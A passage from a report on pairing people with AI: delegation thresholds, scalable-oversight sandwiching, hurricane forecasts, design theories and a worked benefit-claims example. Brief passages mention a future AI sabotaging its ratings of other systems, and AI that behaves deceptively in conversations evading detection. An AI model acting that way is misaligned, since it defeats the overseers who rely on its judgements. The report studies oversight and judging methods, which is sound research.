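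Two results suggest that the gain is not all luck. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and a threshold of 0.62 still worked with new ratings in the later round. But every round used the same sentences and the same AI verdicts, so the later ratings can't show whether low confidence would pick out the right sentences in another set.

A proper test would fix the threshold first, then apply it to sentences that weren't used to choose it. If people and the AI disagreed on four in ten of the sentences given to people, detecting a gain of 1.6 points would take about 1,800 new sentences, according to the formula for pilot size.

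In their follow-up, led by Jain, Xu and colleagues did separate the two steps, setting their thresholds on 40% of the questions and testing them on the remaining 952. This produced the gain of only 0.4 points mentioned earlier. They calculate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so it can't establish that there was any gain.

The tasks and the model were also different, so the smaller gain doesn't show how much of the earlier result came from choosing the threshold on the same data. More fundamentally, the AI's low confidence no longer identified questions on which people were better. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5 Mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. Questions that were too hard for the AI were often too hard for the raters as well. On questions about deceptive AI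 behaviour, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy on the 122 questions rose to 38.3%, which put them ahead of the AI by less than one question. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the AI got right but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

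In another arrangement, the AI split each question into parts and handed off the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by about 42 points on difficult science questions. It did not help detect deception, because the AI split up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

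All the participants were members of the public, so experts might do better, especially on the science questions. The comparison of the two studies suggests that developers could test people on a sample of the AI's least confident cases before delegating any. If people are no more accurate than the AI on that sample, sending them more such cases will not help.

### CriticGPT and sandwiching

Other researchers have tried to improve human judgement by letting people work directly with an AI. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), for example, points out faults in code written by AI. Jain and colleagues report that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone, which is the familiar pattern of augmentation without complementarity.

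When the task is finding faults, a single score can miss part of what people contribute. A critic that reports more faults will find more real ones, but it will also report more false ones. Suppose an AI lists 12 bugs in a program, of which 8 are real, and a programmer removes 3 of the 4 false ones. The pair has found no more bugs than the AI did alone, but whoever fixes the program will waste less time.

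Sandwiching experiments place a model between non-experts, who have less knowledge of a subject than the model, and experts, who know enough to mark its answers. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help. Researchers use this arrangement to test methods now, while experts can still tell whether they work, for a future in which AI systems have more knowledge than anyone.

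Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes experiments in which people answered questions after chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided, so even ordinary conversation with a model produced complementarity. The experiments took place in 2022, when models made more mistakes for people to catch.

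The DeepMind study has a similar structure. Its raters were untrained, its AI was more accurate than they were, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. Even with help, people who rated every sentence were no more accurate than the AI. People added to the AI's accuracy only when they rated just the sentences on which its confidence was low.

These methods need someone who can mark the answers. Jain and colleagues expect marking to become harder as models improve, because researchers will no longer be able to distinguish an AI's ratings from those of experts. At that point, researchers would not be able to tell from a disagreement alone whether the AI or the expert was wrong.

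### How an advantage can expire

Chess is the best-known example of a human contribution that did not last. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Their success suggested that skill at working with the machines could matter more than skill at chess. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any person that someone who overrules one will usually choose a worse move.

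Forecasts of where hurricanes will go may be changing in the same way, and much faster. The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast of each storm's track and strength every six hours. Its specialists study the output of many computer models and decide how much weight to give each. The official forecast therefore combines human judgment with model output, and anyone can later compare it with each model's own prediction.

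The National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts for the Atlantic set accuracy records at every forecast length in 2024 (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). The center first used the new AI weather models in its real-time work in 2025. That year, its official Atlantic forecasts beat most other guidance, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The exception was Google DeepMind's model, which was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model beat the official forecasts from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

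By September 2026 the gap had widened. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that the DeepMind model's track forecasts had beaten the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. Official Atlantic forecasts in 2025 had an average five-day error of 162 nautical miles, and an error 30% smaller would be about 113. The 2026 figures cover only part of the season and a different mix of storms, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

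The specialists could see AI guidance while they worked. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Dan Brown of the hurricane center told AFP the center had used AI models since late June 2025, and in 2026 added DeepMind's model to some of the tools that combine several forecasts. So the experts with AI advice predicted storm tracks less accurately than the best AI alone.

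They may still have used the advice sensibly. Nobody knew at the start of the season which model would turn out best, and a model with one good year behind it might have been lucky. Forecasters who wait for more evidence before trusting a new model will be less accurate than the model if it really is better. A cautious forecaster had reason to hesitate when Hurricane Isaias approached in October 2026, because conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

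The specialists also try to keep their forecasts steady. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every few hours, and a county can't start and cancel an evacuation each time. The center therefore changes its forecasts gradually, and Lowry says it knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller errors overall but jumped around much more than the official forecast. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), a television station's copy of Lowry's article, quotes a former center official who thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

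Consistency may not remain a human advantage, since a program could also smooth a model's forecasts. An adequate test would compare the specialists with both the AI's raw forecast and a smoothed version of it.

People had kept more of their advantage in predicting a storm's strength. In 2026, DeepMind's model only kept pace with the official strength forecasts. The most accurate forecasts came from a program that combines several models according to their past accuracy and corrects their usual errors. Cangialosi and colleagues report that in 2025 the specialists were also better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly. An organisation can therefore still have a reason to involve people in one part of a job after losing it in another.

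Medicine may be moving in the same direction, since physicians added least to the strongest language model in the study that merged their diagnoses.

The formula for the gain from delegation shows why that gain can disappear quickly. Suppose a new version of the DeepMind fact-checker has low confidence on only 140 of the 1,918 sentences, and people are 5 points more accurate than the AI on those. Both the share given to people and their lead have halved, so the gain falls from 1.6 points to less than 0.4. If the AI became as accurate as people on its low-confidence sentences, the gain would be zero.

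### The case that a human share will last

People who expect humans to keep contributing often start with values. An AI might check a date better than any person, but whether a reply is respectful or a risk is worth taking depends partly on what people want. Jain and colleagues even say that humans are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences. They add that these preferences change, so an AI that has learned today's preferences will still have to consult people about new situations.

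Bridgers, Jain and colleagues introduced this research in a short blog post, where a reader objected to the claim about preferences. The reader argued that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their earlier answer when they think about how they reached it. A capable AI might also learn to predict what people will say in situations they have never faced.

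In the discussion of the post *Human-AI Complementarity*, one participant accepted that quick judgements can be unreliable and suggested drawing on experts from different cultures, giving people time to deliberate, and using AI to help them think through the consequences of their values. A further comment called it hopeless to rely mainly on making people more accurate, because people are not consistent enough even in neutral conditions.

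A person's answer doesn't always show what they would want after reflection, so a developer can't treat every human rating as correct. But an AI's predictions of people's considered wishes still have to be checked against something that comes from people at some stage. People therefore have a lasting role in setting the standard, though they may not be needed to judge individual cases.

People may also add lasting value when they have information the AI lacks. Brown pointed out that a specialist uses live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, and an algorithm doesn't. But these data are already digital, so a developer may be able to remove the specialist's advantage by giving them to the model.

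A third argument is that people provide an independent check. Jain and colleagues note that a future AI might sabotage its ratings of other systems. People can also sabotage ratings, but institutions have long experience guarding against dishonest people. A mixture of human and AI raters may also be harder to fool, because a model that learns to exploit the weaknesses of one kind still has to fool the other.

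For this argument to hold, people must judge before they see the AI's answer, but they don't have to be more accurate than the AI on average. The DeepMind raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts missed many mistakes that unaided raters caught.

Independent checking also takes more work for each AI error it catches as the AI improves. In one set of factual questions that Xu and colleagues collected, the AI was right on 98.3% and people on 81.7%. Even a perfect way of choosing between their answers could add at most 1.7 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. If their errors are independent, the AI alone will be wrong on about 14 of every 1,000 questions, and the people alone on about 180. Someone who investigated every disagreement would find about 13 human mistakes for each AI mistake. That might be worth the effort if an AI error could kill someone, but it is hardly worth it for trivia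 questions.

A cheaper option is to have careful experts check a small random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong, without replacing its answers in the other cases. This would not raise accuracy directly, but it could reveal that a new version of the AI was less accurate than the previous one.

Researchers who worked on human–AI complementarity at Google DeepMind are betting that people will have strengths that complement AI's for many years. In 2026 they left to found Sampura Research, a London-based nonprofit, with an $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $4 million of which is pledged for later. For the first six months they plan to concentrate on better "judges", which are people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI's behaviour is correct and matches human intentions. They intend to publish a ranking of judges, and later to work on using judges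 to train, test and monitor advanced models.

Ranking the judges will require correct answers to score them against. That is manageable for factual claims that experts can check, but harder for some of the other problems the founders want to cover, such as cultural bias or emotional dependence on AI companions, because reasonable people can disagree about individual cases. A judge that matched the majority of one group of raters might score well and still misrepresent everyone else.

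## Is there a theory that can guide the design of a pairing?

A new model can remove a human advantage within a year, and measuring every pairing from scratch is slow and expensive. A theory would help if it let designers judge a pairing before they built it. Such a theory should:

- name the source of the expected gain, such as a fact that staff know and the model doesn't
- predict the size of the gain before the system exists
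- choose the way of combining the two partners, such as advice or delegation
- state what result would refute it

Bridge engineers have a theory like this. Before a beam is made, they can calculate how much load it will bear, and they would have to revise the theory if sound beams kept breaking under lighter loads. None of the main proposals about pairing people with AI passes all four tests.

### Reasoning, memory and attention

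Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, offer the broadest proposal. They draw on research into collective intelligence, which studies why some groups solve problems better than others, and divide a team's thinking into three functions:

| | What AI could contribute | What people could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Pointing out conflicting goals and hidden assumptions | Weighing values and taking responsibility |
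| **Memory** | Retrieving past decisions and tracking who knows what | Checking sources and adding know-how that nobody has written down |
| **Attention** | Watching large streams of data and raising alerts | Judging ambiguous or unfamiliar situations |

Coordination rules link these functions by setting who decides what. Gonzalez and colleagues give five design principles. A team should define its goals and limits, set up shared records, organise alerts and the questioning of AI output, divide the roles, and keep training and evaluating. For loans, they suggest that AI score the risks while officers decide borderline cases and explain the decisions.

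The loan example doesn't answer the hardest question, whether the officers are more accurate than the AI on borderline cases. In Xu and colleagues' study, unaided people did even worse than the AI on the questions where it was least confident.

The framework names possible sources of gain only in general terms, much as the Fitts list did. The closest it comes to a forecast is the claim that pairing helps most in complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors, including classification, prediction and diagnosis. Gonzalez and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for this, but in that analysis pairs did worse than the better partner on decision tasks, which include all three. The claim could still be true of pairs whose members' errors differ enough, but Gonzalez and colleagues don't say how much is enough or how large the gain would be. A defender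 of the framework can also attribute any pair's failure to poor coordination.

A few of the framework's claims are easier to test, such as that trust and shared knowledge can weaken when people are in the minority on a team. The researchers acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* fairly describes the work as a common vocabulary for diagnosing where teams will succeed or fail. A design team could use the principles as a checklist but would have to look elsewhere for numbers.

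### Smart glasses for teachers

Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, started from one workplace instead of a general framework. They studied classrooms where students learn mathematics from an AI tutor, which adapts exercises and hints to each student, while a teacher walks around and helps. They asked teachers what "superpowers" they would want. Teachers said they learned a lot from students' faces and posture, so they needed a tool that let them keep their eyes on the class.

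The result was Lumilo, smart glasses that display symbols above students' heads. A red question mark, for example, means the student is unlikely to master a skill without help from outside the software. Teachers could also look at a student's recent mistakes, which they often used to second-guess the AI's diagnosis.

The pairing was expected to help because the partners could see and do different things. The AI tracked every student's work, while the teacher knew the students and could respond in ways the software could not. In one lesson, Lumilo indicated that a student might be off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, and learned that the student had just been through a break-up. The teacher offered a day off from mathematics.

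Holstein and Aleven also used a method called causal alignment analysis. Designers choose the outcome they want, then work backwards to the student behaviour that would produce it, the teacher behaviour that would encourage this, and the display that would prompt the teacher. They refined Lumilo in pilots with 14 teachers and 304 students, checking each time whether teachers' attention had moved as intended.

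They then ran a trial with 343 students in 18 classrooms, of whom 286 attended throughout. Teachers wore the full glasses in some classes, glasses that could only show a student's screen in others, and no glasses in the rest. Students learned most with the full version and least without glasses. Teachers with the full version spent more time on students who had started with lower scores, and those students gained the most.

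This work passes the test of naming a source, and it states a chain of causes that data could have contradicted, for instance if teachers had ignored the symbols. But it did not predict how much students would learn, and the designers found the arrangement by trial and revision. Every class in the trial had both a teacher and an AI tutor, so the results show that one pairing was better than another but do not compare the pair with either partner alone. A school that plans to keep its teachers may not need that comparison.

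*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) proposes, as a next step, letting teachers change what the AI tutor does, such as having it ask a particular student to explain each answer. Teachers would then have authority over the AI as well as information from it. So far, this is only a proposal.

### Teams with several people and systems

Most of the mathematics of complementarity covers one person and one AI. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) extends it to larger teams by drawing the order of work as a tree. Each person or system supplies a prediction, and each fork merges two predictions into one, until only one remains for the whole team.

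Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 6 days, a nurse expects 10 and an AI predicts 5. Averaging the doctor's and nurse's estimates first gives 8, and averaging that with the AI's gives 6.5. Averaging the nurse's and AI's estimates first gives 7.5, and averaging that with the doctor's gives 6.75. The results differ because the order changes how much each estimate counts. Ferrario proves that, for weighted averages, a team can change the order and keep the same final answer by adjusting the weights. In this example, starting with the nurse and AI still gives 6.5 if the nurse's estimate has a weight of one third in the first average and the doctor's has a weight of one quarter in the second.

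In practice, order can also matter because people change their minds when they see someone else's answer, but the model treats every prediction as fixed.

Ferrario also sets a stricter standard for complementarity, which requires the team to beat the best prediction available on each case, not just the member with the best average. In the earlier table of 100 cases, a pair that settled every disagreement correctly would beat the AI by 7 points but gain nothing by this standard. No team can therefore meet the standard by choosing among its members' answers.

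Averaging probabilities for a yes-or-no question can't beat both forecasts on a given case either. If a doctor gives a 70% chance of illness and an AI gives 80%, any average lies between the two. The better forecast is 80% if the patient is ill and 70% if not, so the team has to move outside that range to do better than both. This can be reasonable if half of such patients are ill and the doctor and AI rely on independent evidence. Their odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 then multiply to 28 to 3, or about 90%. If both relied on the same evidence, 90% would be overconfident. In Ferrario's simulations, a few confident mistakes could outweigh many small improvements.

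For numerical estimates, Ferrario gives a formula for the best fixed weights and shows that combining helps only if the person tends to disagree with the AI in the direction opposite to the AI's error. An organisation can check this condition on past cases and calculate the gain. This helps it choose a rule for merging independent answers, but doesn't predict what people will do with advice. Because the theorems follow from their assumptions, an experiment could only show that the assumptions don't fit a workplace. Ferrario leaves tests on real teams to future work. The impossibility results shouldn't discourage an organisation that only needs to beat its best single option.

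### Forecasting arrangements that nobody has tried

A method from economics comes closest to passing all four tests. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure how people perform and use a summary of those measurements to calculate how other arrangements would do, without modeling how people reason. Two of the three also worked on the experiment with radiologists described earlier.

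In a test of the method on fact-checking, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. But showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

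The method accurately predicted how arrangements outside the original data would perform. For *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), the researchers registered the arrangements they would test before the second round of the experiment, which they planned for 2,000 participants, so the results could have refuted the method.

A designer can therefore use the method to choose a way of combining the partners and to make a testable prediction of the result. The method is weaker at explaining where a gain comes from, because it doesn't show why people are right on cases that the AI gets wrong. It also needs data from people who have already worked with an AI, so a designer could use it to improve an existing system but not to forecast the gain from one that nobody has built.

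### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario is also the lead author of the paper that gave the formal definition of complementarity at the start of this report. In it, Ferrario and colleagues call Gonzalez and colleagues' framework "neither formal nor prescriptive" and object to how researchers use the concept of complementarity.

One objection is that researchers can measure complementarity only after the fact, once they know the right answers. A hospital may know that its doctors and AI did better together last year, but a doctor can't use that result to decide whom to believe about today's patient. The result also doesn't show whether the advantage will last with a new version of the AI. Another objection is that the definition ignores the time and other resources a pair uses. A pair that gains one point counts as a success whether it takes ten seconds or half an hour.

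They describe an imagined forensic laboratory where an examiner and a program compare voices on recordings. Both are accurate and usually agree, so working together improves results only slightly. But the examiner has to document every extra step well enough to defend it in court, which delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory welcomes the small gains when they take little extra work but doesn't pursue them.

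Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past complementarity as evidence that a process is reliable. They draw on computational reliabilism, a philosophical view that people are justified in accepting a computation's result if the process behind it is reliable. Evidence of reliability comes from the process's performance record, how well it meets the standards of its field, and practices such as training, monitoring and controlling updates. Complementarity is part of the performance record, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability.

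The proposal rightly requires more than one favourable comparison, but it uses complementarity for the wrong purpose. Suppose a pair has correctly diagnosed 90% of similar patients. A new patient has much the same reason to accept its diagnosis whether the AI alone would have got 85% or 92% right. The comparison matters mainly to the hospital, which has to decide whether to keep the arrangement. Ferrario and colleagues also give no method for weighing a strong record against poor monitoring, or the reverse. They don't try to predict when complementarity will occur, so the proposal fails most of the four tests.

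Their treatment of costs is more useful to a designer:

net gain = gain − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement the organisation will accept per unit of cost. They suggest setting it by policy, by analogy with thresholds in fields such as health economics, or by consulting the people affected. If an organisation can put a price on both errors and time, it can calculate λ directly. For example, if a minute of staff time costs $1 and an error costs $300, staff must prevent at least one error for every 300 minutes they spend.

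The cost should include only what the pairing adds compared with the alternative, because a person working alone also takes time. Ferrario and colleagues expect high-risk institutions such as hospitals to demand a larger gain per unit of cost, but this follows only if staff time is scarce, because a smaller improvement justifies a minute's work when errors do more harm.

### A procedure with stopping rules

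Without a theory that predicts the gain from pairing, an organisation can take a series of measurements, starting with the cheapest, to rule out poor pairings early. If it abandons a pairing, it should use the person or the AI system alone, whichever performs better, or keep its present arrangement if it can't tell. If the law requires a person to decide, the organisation should compare the pair with the person alone.

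| Step | Stop if |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the right outcome and price errors and staff time | Nobody can establish the right answer, even for a sample |
| 2. State what people should add, and in which cases | Nobody can name a specific strength |
| 3. Measure both partners separately on the same cases | Preventing all of the better partner's errors would cost more than it saves |
| 4. Compute the potential, overall and for the named cases | Settling every disagreement correctly would cost more than it saves |
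| 5. Test whether people know something the model doesn't | Their judgements add nothing to the model's inputs, in which case a better model is the first thing to try |
| 6. Choose the way of combining | Staff can't recognise the promising cases without doing most of the work |
| 7. Run a pilot on fresh cases | The gain is below a minimum set in advance, or the errors fall unfairly on some group |
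| 8. Set a date to retest | The pair is no longer worth its extra cost |

The differences that Rastogi and colleagues list can suggest strengths to look for in step 2. In step 3, both partners must get exactly the same cases. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* ensured this by giving every method identical demand and deliveries. If step 4 reveals too little potential, new instructions for the AI may not create more. Byun and Wilder suspect that developers may need to change how they train models.

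### An office that checks benefit claims

Officers at a hypothetical agency decide all of its 200,000 benefit claims a year. The agency is considering an AI that reads each claim and the claimant's records. In this example, the law allows automatic decisions if claimants can appeal to a person.

The agency counts a decision as right if it matches the result of a full investigation. Investigations cost $100 each, so the agency can afford them only for samples of claims. An officer spends 20 minutes on each claim, at $1 a minute. The agency puts the cost of each wrong decision at $300, whether the decision refuses someone who is entitled or pays someone who isn't. The AI's running costs are small enough to ignore.

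Officers believe they are better at judging claims from people with irregular earnings, such as seasonal workers, because they phone and ask whether the current work will last, whereas the records show only past pay.

The agency picks 2,000 new claims at random. Officers decide them as usual, while the AI records its answers where they can't see them.

| | Ordinary claims (1,800) | Irregular earnings (200) | All claims (2,000) |
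|---|---|---|---|
| Officers right | 90% | 85% | 89.5% |
| AI right | 95% | 75% | 93% |
| Only the officers right | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Only the AI right | 7% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 5% | 3.2% |

The AI is the better partner overall. Its errors cost 7% of $300, or $21 per claim, just above the $20 cost of an officer's time, so the agency continues the assessment. But the potential is only 3.8 points, so settling every disagreement correctly would save $11.40 per claim, less than the officer's time costs. The agency therefore rejects pairing for claims in general.

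The AI should decide ordinary claims by itself. Even a perfect pair would save only $6 per claim. A five-minute check would cost $5 of an officer's time, so it would save money only if the officer caught more than five in six of the AI errors that officers now catch in 20 minutes.

For claims involving irregular earnings, by contrast, settling every disagreement correctly would save up to $60 per claim compared with using the AI alone. Officers do better than the AI on these claims, but the AI is right on a further 10% that officers get wrong, so the two together might do better than officers alone.

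The agency next checks whether the officers know something that isn't in the records. Among irregular claims with nearly identical records, it finds 20 pairs in which officers accepted one claim and refused the other, and exactly one claimant was entitled. The officers chose correctly in 16 of the 20 pairs. By luck alone, they would do this well less than 1% of the time.

The claim form already asks whether earnings vary, so a program can send these claims to officers immediately. Wrong AI verdicts misled people in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, so the agency shows officers the records its AI flags as relevant but hides the AI's verdict. Reading the records takes two extra minutes.

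For the pilot, the agency uses 620 new irregular claims, enough to detect a gain of 5 points if the outcome changes in 20% of cases. Two officers judge each claim separately, one with the AI's selection of records and one without. The agency will keep the AI's help only if accuracy rises by at least 0.7 points, the gain needed to justify the $2 of extra time. Officers are right on 85% of the claims without help and 90% with it, while the AI alone is right on 75%. The margin of error on the 5-point gain is about 3.5 points, so even the low end, about 1.5 points, would cover the cost. The agency also finds no sign that errors fall more heavily on women, older people or migrants.

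By contrast, the City of Amsterdam abandoned a real system of this kind after a pilot from April to July 2023. The algorithm used 15 data points to pick out social assistance applications for investigation, which an employee then checked. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city had already revised the algorithm after biased test results. Some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot.

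In the invented agency, adding the cost of errors to the cost of officers' time gives these totals per claim:

| | Ordinary claims | Irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $15 | $75 |
| Officer alone | $50 | $65 |
| Officer with the AI | at least $29 | $52 |

The agency decides to pair officers with the AI only for the 10% of claims with irregular earnings. Compared with using the AI alone for every claim, this prevents 3,000 errors and saves $460,000 a year after paying for officers' time. The 2,620 investigations cost $262,000, which the savings cover in about seven months.

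The decision doesn't depend on the exact cost of an error. Pairing on irregular claims beats the AI alone whenever an error costs more than about $147, and pairing on ordinary claims can't be worthwhile unless an error costs more than $1,000. If the agency valued the harm of wrongly refusing a family its rent money at $2,000, it would have to reconsider pairing on ordinary claims.

The agency sets a retest for one year later, or sooner if the AI, the claim form or the benefit rules change. It could reduce the officers' advantage by adding their usual questions to the form, which would give the AI some of what officers now learn by phone. If officers with the AI's help remain 90% accurate, the pairing will stop being worthwhile once the AI alone is right on about 83% of irregular claims.
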